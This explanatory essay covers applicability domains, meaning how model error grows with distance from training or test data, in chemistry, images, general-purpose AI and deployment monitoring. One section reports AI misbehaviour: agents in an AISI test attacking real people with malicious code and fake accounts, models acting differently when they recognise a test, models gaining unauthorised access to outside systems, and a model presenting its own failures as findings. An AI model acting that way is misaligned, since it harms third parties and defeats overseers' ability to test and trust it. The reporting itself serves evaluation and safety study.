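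The LPD cannot entirely replace the DI. It is zero everywhere outside the AOA, so a case just past the threshold gets the same value as one far beyond it. LPD values also cannot be compared between models. The model trained on the clustered sample made worse predictions than the one trained on the random sample, but its average LPD was higher (31 versus 18) because its wider threshold let more training cases count as similar.

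### Forty-nine thousand compounds and a few hundred tests

Chemists have studied how distance relates to error for longer than map-makers have, because companies and regulators need predictions for far more compounds than anyone can test. The modern work goes back to Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), who cross-validated models on 20 in-house sets of activity data in *Similarity to molecules in the training set is a good discriminator*. A compound's similarity to the nearest training compound and its number of neighbours above a chosen similarity were both useful for predicting accuracy. These measures correspond closely to the DI and the LPD. Their relation to accuracy did not depend on the modelling method, but it was weaker for many of the more diverse training sets.

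*Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis* (Tetko, Sushko and colleagues, 2008) compared six measures for predicting the errors of twelve models of toxicity to a single-celled organism. The researchers trained the models on 644 compounds, tested them on 449 others, and then used them to predict toxicity for 48,774 compounds on a European list. The measures included the average distance to the nearest training compounds, leverage, and the spread of predictions among several models. Spread was best at separating small errors from large ones.

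Their data also show that variation in the measurements limits how closely predictions can match them at any distance. When the laboratory repeated its measurements, the results had a standard deviation of about 0.38 for chemically reactive compounds and 0.21 for compounds that act as narcotics. A prediction can therefore miss the measured value by more for a reactive compound than for a narcotic, even if the reactive compound is very close to the training data.

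*Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2019) found a serious weakness in using spread to identify errors in predictions of melting points. The models disagreed more as compounds became less similar to the training data, but their disagreement fell again for compounds with little or no similarity to any training compound. Spread therefore missed many of the largest errors, while a measure based on similarity to all the training compounds caught them. Tests on four other properties confirmed the result, although spread remained slightly but consistently better for compounds inside the domain.

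The two studies are compatible if most of Tetko and colleagues' test compounds were inside the domain, which is plausible because all their data came from one laboratory's testing programme. Spread would then be a good way to rank familiar compounds, but recognising unfamiliar ones would require a separate distance check.

Distance is not always the best predictor of error, even on unfamiliar cases. *Machine-Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating the Search of Stable Ternary Alloys* (2023) reports that the smallest distance to the training data was hardly larger for alloy structures with large errors than for others. Averaging the distance over all the atoms in a structure raised its R² with the error to 0.51, but the spread among models' predictions reached 0.84. The chemists' result therefore did not hold for these alloys.

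Distance and error can also be combined. Clark (2009), in *DPRESS*, estimates the uncertainty of a new prediction as

s = s\* + γ\* · d,

where s\* is the model's error on the nearest training compound, *d* is the standardised distance to it, and γ\* is a rate estimated from cross-validation errors around that compound. If s\* is 0.3, γ\* is 0.2 and *d* is 2, the estimate is 0.7. The formula has the same shape as the distance bound, but data supply the rate of increase, so it gives a typical error and not a maximum. Clark trained models on 75 compounds and tested them on 229 others. The estimates agreed well with the actual errors, and only when they included the distance term.

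Recent work supports checking distance alongside a model's own uncertainty. In *Explicit applicability domain calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) note that leading uncertainty methods, including conformal prediction, perform less well on compounds from a different distribution. They conclude that a domain calculation can help show when the stated uncertainty is less reliable.

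The way researchers create distant test cases also affects the result. Fooladi (2025) compares how models perform on familiar and unfamiliar compounds. When the unfamiliar compounds had different molecular cores from the training data, models that did well on familiar compounds also did well on unfamiliar ones (correlation about 0.9). When researchers held out whole clusters of similar compounds, the correlation was only about 0.4. Ordinary test scores are therefore a much poorer guide to choosing a model for compounds from held-out clusters.

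### False reassurance and false alarms

A distance measure can pass the test and still be wrong about many individual cases. It gives false reassurance when the model's prediction is wrong for a nearby case, and a false alarm when the prediction is right for a distant one.

*Odor-Sight* describes a program that predicts whether compounds have an odour, and gives enough detail to count both. The program's domain check accepted 380 of 420 test compounds.

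| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 35 | 345 |
| Outside the domain | 6 | 34 |

The error rate was 9.2 per cent inside the domain and 15 per cent outside, so the check did flag compounds with a higher error rate. But 35 of the 41 errors were inside the domain, and 34 of the 40 warnings concerned correct predictions. The difference in error rates could also be due to chance. If the true rate outside were the same as inside, six or more errors among 40 compounds would still occur about one time in six. The underlying novelty score provides better evidence. It ranked wrong predictions above right ones with an AUC of 0.74. When the researchers calculated the score from the network's final layer instead of an earlier one, the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

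False reassurance has several causes. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* distinguishes compounds that are too unlike the training data from those that are similar to it but behave differently. For example, a small change to a molecule can stop it from fitting its target. L in the distance bound is very large at that point, so the bound allows a large error even at a short distance. *PROFIS* adds that a classifier is unreliable near the boundary between two classes, however many training cases are nearby.

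An unrecorded variable or a changed relation between inputs and outcome (concept shift) is harder to discover. The held-out cases come from the old conditions, so the curve of error against distance looks the same whether or not conditions have changed since. At the sawmill, even if error rose consistently with distance among sound beams, the curve would not reveal errors on infected ones.

A person can also create a near case that fails by slightly altering an input to change the model's prediction. This is called an adversarial input. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering each pixel value by 0.01 at random typically moves the score by about 0.04. Changing each value by the same amount in the direction that raises the score moves it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 15. Both altered images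 are equally far from the original. If two ordinary photographs typically differ by 0.3 per pixel value, they are thirty times as far apart. A test on ordinary cases doesn't measure the model's error on adversarial inputs, because nobody chose those cases to defeat the model.

False alarms are common when the distance measure counts differences that do not affect the model's predictions. A comparison of whole molecules would place the cancer drug imatinib far from the *Odor-Sight* training compounds. But the surroundings of its individual atoms resemble those in the training compounds, so the program's own measure places it inside the envelope. A prediction far from the training data can also be right because the true relation happens to continue as the model assumes.

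### The dispute over whether domains matter outside chemistry

Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a February 2024 post from a drug-discovery company, argues that distance from the training data is a problem peculiar to chemistry. It begins with predictions of how strongly compounds inhibit 37 kinases, a family of proteins that many drugs target. The error rose with distance from the training data for every algorithm, including the company's own, and for every distance measure it tried. Predictions of the effective concentration were typically wrong by a factor of about 3 close to the data and by a factor of 10 to 26 further away. Most drug-like compounds are beyond the usual distance limits, so a chemist who respects those limits can explore very few of them.

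The company then turns to photographs from ImageNet. Two pictures of Persian cats are no closer together, measured pixel by pixel, than a picture of a cat and one of an electric fan. Yet a standard network chose the right class out of 1,000 for 81 per cent of the pictures, and its performance did not correlate with the pixel distance to the nearest training image. The company concludes that image models extrapolate far from their data, and that better algorithms and more data should let chemical models do the same.

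The result for images is believable. The flat curve is a reason to reject pixel distance as a measure for this network, but it does not show that image models have no envelope or that this network would work on any image. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so they showed familiar subjects, such as cats and fans, even though their pixel values were unfamiliar.

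*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) supports this reply with measurements on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All the test images were outside the convex hull of the training images, so in that sense the model always extrapolates. But they were only 1 to 27 per cent of the hull's diameter away from it. Images such as X-rays are much further out, and nobody expects a model trained on CIFAR-10 to classify those.

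Image models do lose accuracy on less extreme changes, as the aircraft detector from Southern California did in the north. Domains therefore matter for images too, though pixel distance is a poor way to define their boundaries.

Variational AI has a stronger case that a domain's size depends on the model. Its follow-up, *Why is QSAR so far behind other forms of machine learning*, suggests that image networks generalise well because they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This is difficult with molecules, which have no fixed "up" direction to align the detectors. If a new kind of model overcame this difficulty, its errors might grow more slowly with distance and its users could justify a wider domain.

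So far, larger models have not clearly widened the domain in which predictions are reliable. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared models on several prediction tasks. For inhibitors of one kinase, EGFR, a large pretrained model was best with 500 training compounds, but a random forest was best with 1,000 or more. On two toxicity tasks, neither type was clearly ahead. These results concern accuracy, not how it declines with distance, so a larger model might still have a wider domain without a better average score.

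Some machine-learning models can predict values outside the range of their training data, although practitioners sometimes claim that none can extrapolate. Practical Cheminformatics' *Machine Learning Models Don’t Extrapolate* (2025) argues that a model trained on compounds that work at concentrations between 5 and 100 micromolar can never predict 0.1. This is true of a random forest, but a linear regression will predict values of any size if its inputs are extreme enough. Only measured outcomes at that distance from the training data can show whether those predictions are any good.

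## General-purpose AI models and their test populations

The models in the earlier sections each had one job and a fixed list of inputs. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, accepts almost any request in words, so its users choose the task and can change it every few minutes. Developers do not publish the full training data, so users cannot calculate how far a request is from it. Even if they could, a request close to the training data might still be unlike any on which the model was tested.

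Users do have test results, mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading. The test tasks are therefore the usable reference set. The envelope also includes the test conditions, such as whether the model could search the web, how many attempts it had and which safety filters were on. Users need to know how much their own requests and conditions differ from those in the test.

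### Measuring the distance from test tasks to real requests

A user could measure this with an embedding, the list of features that a language model computes for a passage of text:

1. Collect the test tasks, with the model's result on each, and a random sample of real requests.
2. Embed both sets with the same language model, and rescale every list of features to length 1.
3. For each real request, find the distance to the nearest test task.
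4. For each test task, find the distance to the nearest other test task, treating variants of one task as a unit. Use these distances to set a threshold.
5. Grade the model's work on some requests at every distance, and check that failures become more common as distance grows.

For lists of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1.

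Suppose an accounting firm samples 1,000 of its requests, and 380 are beyond the threshold. The benchmark score is then evidence about at most 62 per cent of the firm's use, give or take 3 points for sampling error.

The main weakness is that embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. "Prepare this client's tax return" has nearly the same embedding whether the client has one payslip or a box of partnership records. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, shows how much the wording of a task can leave out. Its 50 tax assignments come with 1,789 files, or about 36 each. The firm should also record the number of files, the time a person would need, and how precisely the request defines a good result.

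The studies below go straight to the fifth step. People graded models on real work, and the results can be set beside benchmark scores.

### Two models with the same benchmark score

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for the highest score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

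Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, had about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt per task without human help. The percentages are the average share of items met on the list Epoch would use to judge a person's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65 per cent does not mean 65 per cent of the work is done, because the model may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

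Two models can tie on an index and still perform differently at work, because an average score depends on the mix of tasks, just as the sawmill's average error depended on its mix of thick and thin beams. Suppose one model succeeds on 90 per cent of maths tasks and 60 per cent of writing tasks, and another on 70 per cent and 80 per cent. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both tasks, each model scores 75 per cent. For a user whose requests are nine-tenths writing and the rest maths, the first model succeeds 63 per cent of the time and the second 79 per cent.

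The index does hide differences of this kind. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Users who know the mix of their own requests can correct for this by weighting the separate scores for each kind of task. But reweighting doesn't help with work that the benchmarks leave out, such as designing a chart in a particular organisation's style.

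The 17-point gap is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average gap of up to about 17 points is within the usual 95 per cent range for chance. In October, the two companies' leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65 per cent. The November result is good evidence that equal index scores do not guarantee equally good work, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be on another set of Epoch's tasks, and even weaker evidence of how large it would be in another office.

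Epoch's tasks are also not a random sample of its work. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the average lower than it would be for the whole job.

### Other samples of real work

Claude Fable 5.1 took at least three tests built from professional work, with very different results.

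| Test | Tasks | What the figure measures | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, October 2026 | 11 from Epoch's own work | Average share of grading items met | 65% |
| Real-SWE | 10 from companies' private software | Share of attempts that solved the task | 38.8% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments | Share of attempts that met at least 95% of the grading standard | 9.6% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the third column. A model that meets 65 per cent of the items on every task scores 65 per cent by Epoch's measure and zero by Surge AI's. Epoch's figure may matter to someone who can fix an incomplete draft, but someone who must send the work out as it is needs Surge AI's.

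The companies that ran the last two tests sell AI-related services, so they have an interest in showing where models fall short. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 scored attempts by eight combinations of model and software, or eight per task for each combination. Repeating a task makes its result more precise, but the study still covers only ten tasks.

Even the ranking of models depends on the sample. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but found it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. Most work delegated to AI looks more ordinary. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that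 AI now does all or nearly all of some task they or their team used to give to another person. The most common of these tasks were analysing data, reading work documents and maintaining records.

A test of real jobs can also leave out the hardest ones. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a study by the freelance marketplace Upwork of 322 jobs that clients had paid for and accepted. Upwork kept only fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope and excluded open-ended and complex work, so the completion rate does not measure performance on vague requests from clients who have not yet decided what they want.

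### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar requests

Some AI services use a second model, called a safety classifier, to screen for harmful requests and block them or send them to a different model. Its developers test it on examples of harmful and harmless requests, but the mix of requests it receives in use can be very different.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. It catches 950 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 10 of the harmless ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. It then screens a million real requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its error rates stay the same, it catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are correct.

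The error rates can change as well. A classifier tested on everyday questions may flag far more than 1 per cent of a biologist's harmless requests, because they share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Harmful requests may also be harder to catch in use than in the test, because people who want to misuse the model can reword their requests until they get through.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had classifiers that flagged some requests, which the service then passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that this happened on 2 per cent of the tasks in its benchmark of office work. Anthropic put the average across actual use at under 5 per cent of sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. Neither is an error rate, since some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous.

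An average also hides differences between users. The software engineer Addy Osmani reports that several of his harmless requests went to the older model, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trials. One person's experience can't establish a rate, but it suggests that people in medicine or computer security may trigger the classifier much more often than the average user.

The benchmark score overstates performance for users whose requests go to the older model more often than the benchmark's tasks do. Suppose the new model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and the older one on 60 per cent. If the older model handles 2 per cent of the benchmark, the combined score is 79.6 per cent. A medical statistician whose requests go to the older model 30 per cent of the time would have a success rate of 74 per cent.

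### When a model recognises a test

A language model can often detect from a request that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Testers usually record the task and the result, but they have no reliable record of whether the model treated the situation as real, so the envelope is missing an important condition.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the episodes it treats as tests and 10 per cent of those it treats as real. If it treats 80 per cent of test episodes as tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. If it treats 5 per cent of episodes in real use as tests, the rate in real use will be about 9.6 per cent. The tasks could be identical in both settings, so the difference would look like concept shift to anyone who recorded only the tasks.

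An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. The institute was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

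In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it mistook the target for part of an exercise, though it may not have treated the statement as true. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A test made of questions about right and wrong would therefore have misrepresented how the model behaved as an agent.

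Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The replay therefore cannot show whether the lower rate means that they are safer or that they behave better when they recognise a test.

The original rate does not directly apply to ordinary use either. AISI ran the test with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had also mistakenly set up the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents toward more extreme methods. AISI said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training, which is meant to make them follow human intentions and values, needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

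A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such incidents seem rare in its records. But those records come from tests and training, where real connections to outside systems are unusual.

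### A finding that depends on limited ability

Some safety findings hold only while a model lacks certain abilities. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

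If the risk had been low because the models reliably had the right goals, there would be some reason to expect the same of a successor with similar training. A finding that rests on the models' limited ability gives no such reason, because developers are trying to make models more capable. Similarly, if a bridge is judged safe only because no lorry in the district is heavy enough to break it, that judgement no longer holds when somebody buys a heavier lorry.

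The review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

An assessment can state in advance the conditions under which its findings apply to later models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this also applied to future models within a specified scope. If a finding depends on a model's limited ability, the scope should include a maximum level of ability, and someone has to be able to measure whether a new model exceeds it.

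Measuring the upper limit of a model's abilities is becoming difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish a limit from the tasks alone. Drawing also on evidence from earlier models and from Anthropic, it judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, a further METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

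The models' position is uncertain even on the coverage date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If both happened at once, a new model could fall outside the scope of the old finding while its test results still looked reassuring.

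### How far broad training helps

Large models often do well on tasks unlike any in their published tests. Their training covers so many subjects that a task far from every test task may still be close to something in their training data. In terms of the distance bound, their error may grow slowly with distance from the test tasks.

A video game provides a fairly clean check. Epoch tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online, so high scores could have come from memorised advice. The researchers therefore also used its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report the share of games won at the hardest setting:

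| | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | about 95% |

The model's win rate rose from 17 per cent in the original game to 35 per cent in the sequel, but this does not show that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Its win rate also rose relative to that of the top players, from a fifth of theirs to over a third, so there is no sign that it depended on knowledge of the older game. However, the two games are closely related, so the sequel tested the model only slightly outside familiar conditions.

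Freelance work covers a much wider range. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Better software around the models accounts for part of the increase, but a gain this large across such varied projects would be hard to explain if the models had improved only on tasks like those in the usual benchmarks.

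These results make it unreasonable to assume that a general-purpose model will fail on a new kind of request, but they do not provide an error figure for that request. The remaining failures also follow a pattern that a measure of distance between topics would miss. In Epoch's October tests, models did better on clearly defined work than on work that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to run a small experiment on other language models, a subject on which it has plenty of material to draw. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

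## Monitoring for migration and deciding what to do

Migration is a change in many cases over time, so people have to monitor the whole stream of cases to detect it. A distance can show that one case is unusual, but a few unusual cases turn up in any week even if use has not changed. The simplest measure is the share of cases beyond the distance threshold. The baseline is the share of validated cases beyond it, which is usually above zero.

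### Comparing each week with the validation

Suppose a hospital's model scores 1,000 patients a week, and 5 per cent of the validation patients were beyond the threshold. Even if the patient population doesn't change, the weekly share beyond the threshold will vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two weeks is √2 times as large, or about 1 percentage point.

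Now suppose that the true share rises by 0.4 points a week.

| Week | Expected share | Rise since last week, in standard errors | Rise since validation, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.8% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6.2% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 7.0% | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Someone who compares each week only with the previous one will probably never notice the rise, however long it continues. Alaska Airlines had the same problem when it judged each maintenance interval against the previous one. If the share were still the same as in the validation, chance alone would produce a value as high as week 5's in fewer than one week in 200. The weekly comparison is still useful because it catches sudden jumps, such as the start of the pandemic.

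Pooling several weeks can reveal the rise sooner. The average share over the first four weeks is 6 per cent, with a standard error of 0.34 points, which puts it 2.9 standard errors above the baseline. But a long average dilutes a recent rise, and every extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If the hospital checks once a week and investigates anything more than two standard errors above the baseline, it will probably have at least one false alarm a year. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about one in ten.

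The baseline is also an estimate. If it comes from 500 validation patients, its standard error is nearly 1 point, and the rise by week 5 is only 1.7 times the standard error of the difference. A small validation set therefore makes later migration harder to detect. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if the same patients return week after week.

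A hospital-wide total can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose one ward supplies 50 of the 1,000 patients, and its share beyond the threshold rises from 5 to 25 per cent. The hospital's overall share rises by 1 percentage point, or 1.5 standard errors, while the ward's share rises by 20 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. The hospital should therefore also track the share by ward, site and purpose.

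A higher share is a reason to find out what changed, but the share alone cannot prove whether the model has become less accurate. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested several monitors of a simulated mental-health classifier with 22 inputs. One monitor compared each input's distribution with its original distribution. It gave occasional alerts even before the drift began, as expected with 22 comparisons at every step, and the alerts did not follow the size of the drift. The three most important inputs showed no detectable change. Nearest-neighbour distance would probably have failed as well, since it also depends only on the inputs.

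### Keeping untested cases out of the reference set

Adding every new case to the reference set is a mistake, because the distances can then look reassuring while use moves steadily outward. Suppose the sawmill's longest tested beam is 4 metres, and its software flags any order more than 0.4 metres from the nearest case in the reference set. The software also adds every order to that set to keep it up to date. If customers ask for slightly longer beams each time, each order can fall within 0.4 metres of the previous one, and the software won't flag any of them.

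| Order | Length | Distance to nearest stored case | Distance to nearest tested beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Second | 4.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Fourth | 5.2 m | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| Seventh | 6.1 m | 0.3 m | 2.1 m |

The software never raises an alarm, although the mill has not tested any beam longer than 4 metres to breaking point. The stored orders make later orders look familiar, but they don't show whether the formula was right. A hospital makes the same mistake if it replaces its reference set every month with the latest patients.

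The rule is that a case joins the reference set only after people know its outcome and have checked the model's error on it. In practice, this has several consequences:

- The outcome must be the one the model predicted, measured independently of the model. A roof that stays up does not count.
- People must add cases with large errors as well as small ones, and store the error with each case. If the mill added only the beams that the formula got right, the set would make the formula look accurate everywhere.
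- The cases with known outcomes may be a biased sample. A bank, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records say little about the kinds of applicant it always refuses.
- One checked case is weak evidence about its surroundings, but it is enough to bring everything near it within a nearest-neighbour threshold. People should require several before they treat a new region as validated.

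The original reference set should be kept unchanged so that anyone can see how far use has moved since the first validation. Unlabelled cases are also worth keeping, in a separate store, because they show where use is heading and which outcomes people most need to collect.

### Measuring error when outcomes arrive late

Distance cannot reveal a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, so people also need to monitor the model's error. This works well if outcomes arrive quickly. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a second kind of monitor was set to raise an alarm when the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell by more than 5 per cent. When outcomes were available immediately, it raised the alarm soon after accuracy began to fall, but with the delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the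 simulation ended.

The first outcomes to arrive can also mislead. If a model predicts how long patients will stay, a week after admission the hospital has outcomes only for those who stayed less than a week. The model's errors may be much smaller for these patients than for those still in the hospital. The hospital should therefore group errors by the week of the prediction and wait until nearly all the outcomes for that week are in before assessing them.

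When people can establish the outcome early, checking a random sample is faster. Suppose doctors review 100 random cases a month and the model is usually wrong on 10 per cent of them. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so one month's sample will clearly reveal only a large rise, to 16 per cent or more.

A technique called prediction-powered estimation gives a more precise error rate than the sample alone if a second program can estimate outcomes reasonably accurately. The second program estimates the outcome of every case, and people use the sample to correct for its mistakes. Suppose its estimates imply that the hospital's model was wrong on 8 per cent of 1,000 patients. For the 100 patients whose outcomes doctors established, its estimates imply 7 errors, but there were actually 10. Adding the difference of 3 percentage points gives an estimated error rate of 11 per cent.

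*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average error since the start of monitoring with its error under the original conditions. It uses a sequential test, which people can apply after every new batch of cases. But this average reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate was 6 per cent for 50 weeks and has been 12 per cent for the last five, the average is only 6.5 per cent.

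Other methods don't need recent outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that many detectors of distribution shift raise false alarms when the shift is harmless. It instead tracks disagreement between models, and proves that this detects a loss of accuracy under certain assumptions about how the data change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes tests that estimate a model's current accuracy and how much of the lost accuracy each possible repair would recover, so that engineers can make the most useful repair first.

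These methods are useful when outcomes take years to observe, but their assumptions are hardest to check when conditions have changed. An alarm is a good reason to collect some outcomes early, but it would be unwise to stop collecting them just because the method hasn't raised one.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how many cases are outside the envelope, how serious a mistake would be, and whether anybody can measure the outcomes.

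| Response | When it fits | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | A case is slightly past the threshold, the user can check the prediction, and a mistake would do little harm | People start to ignore frequent warnings |
| Abstain, meaning give no prediction | A wrong prediction would be worse than none | Users need another way to decide, or they may alter the inputs to get an answer |
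| Pass the case to a person | Someone can judge such cases better than the model | Staff time |
| Restrict use | Most distant cases come from one identifiable group, such as a new clinic | The group loses a model that may have worked well |
| Collect outcomes and extend the envelope in steps | The new cases will keep coming and people can measure their outcomes | Tests take time and money |
| Retrain | The measured error is too large, and there are enough outcomes from the new conditions | The new model needs its own validation |
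| Withdraw the model | Errors are serious and widespread, or an important condition has changed and nobody can check the effect | Users also lose the model where it still works |

A hospital can combine several responses. For example, it might stop using its model to guide care at a new clinic but keep running it there, hide the predictions from doctors, and later compare them with the outcomes. This produces the missing evidence without putting patients at risk.

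The sawmill could extend its envelope half a metre at a time. Before quoting for beams of 4 to 4.5 metres, it decides that no prediction may be more than 20 per cent too high, then breaks 60 beams of those lengths. If all 60 pass, the true share of bad predictions at those lengths is probably below 5 per cent. If the mill broke only 20 and all passed, the share could be as high as 14 per cent. If the formula passes, the mill moves on to 4.5 to 5 metres. The lengths grow as they would in envelope migration, but the mill tests the formula before each increase.

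Retraining, often the first remedy people think of, cannot help with the infected beams while the formula's inputs contain no sign of the fungus. It also produces a different model, so the old error figure no longer applies, and the hospital has to recalculate the importance weights and the threshold.

For referrals to a person, a rough calculation can show where to set the limit. Let C be the cost of a serious mistake, r the cost of a review, e the chance of a serious mistake by the model at that distance, and h the reviewer's chance of one. A review is worth its cost if

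(e − h) · C > r.

If a mistake costs €2,000, a review costs €60 and the reviewer is wrong 4 per cent of the time, then review saves money on average when the model's chance of a mistake is above 7 per cent. The curve of error against distance shows how far out that happens. The reviewer's accuracy also needs testing on distant cases, because these may be hard for people too. The engineers who overrode Crater's prediction had no test results for their own judgement either.

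### Ignored alarms and a rising threshold

Every alarm takes staff time to review. At the baseline of 5 per cent, the hospital has 50 distant patients a week. If each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 17 hours a week, rising to about 23 at 7 per cent. Most will find nothing wrong, since even a good distance measure flags many correct predictions. Staff who see repeated false alarms may understandably stop looking closely.

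They also have a reason to ask for a higher threshold. If the manager raises it until only 5 per cent of patients are beyond it, the workload falls and the monitoring chart returns to normal. But 20 patients a week who would have had a review no longer get one, and nobody has learned anything new about the model's error on them. If this happens every few months, the threshold follows the drift, which is itself a form of migration.

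The hospital can make this less likely by requiring measurements of the model's errors at the longer distances before anyone raises the threshold, and by having someone other than the person responsible for the workload approve the change. It can also follow Rasmussen's advice to make boundaries visible by showing staff the share of patients beyond the original threshold and the share beyond the current one.

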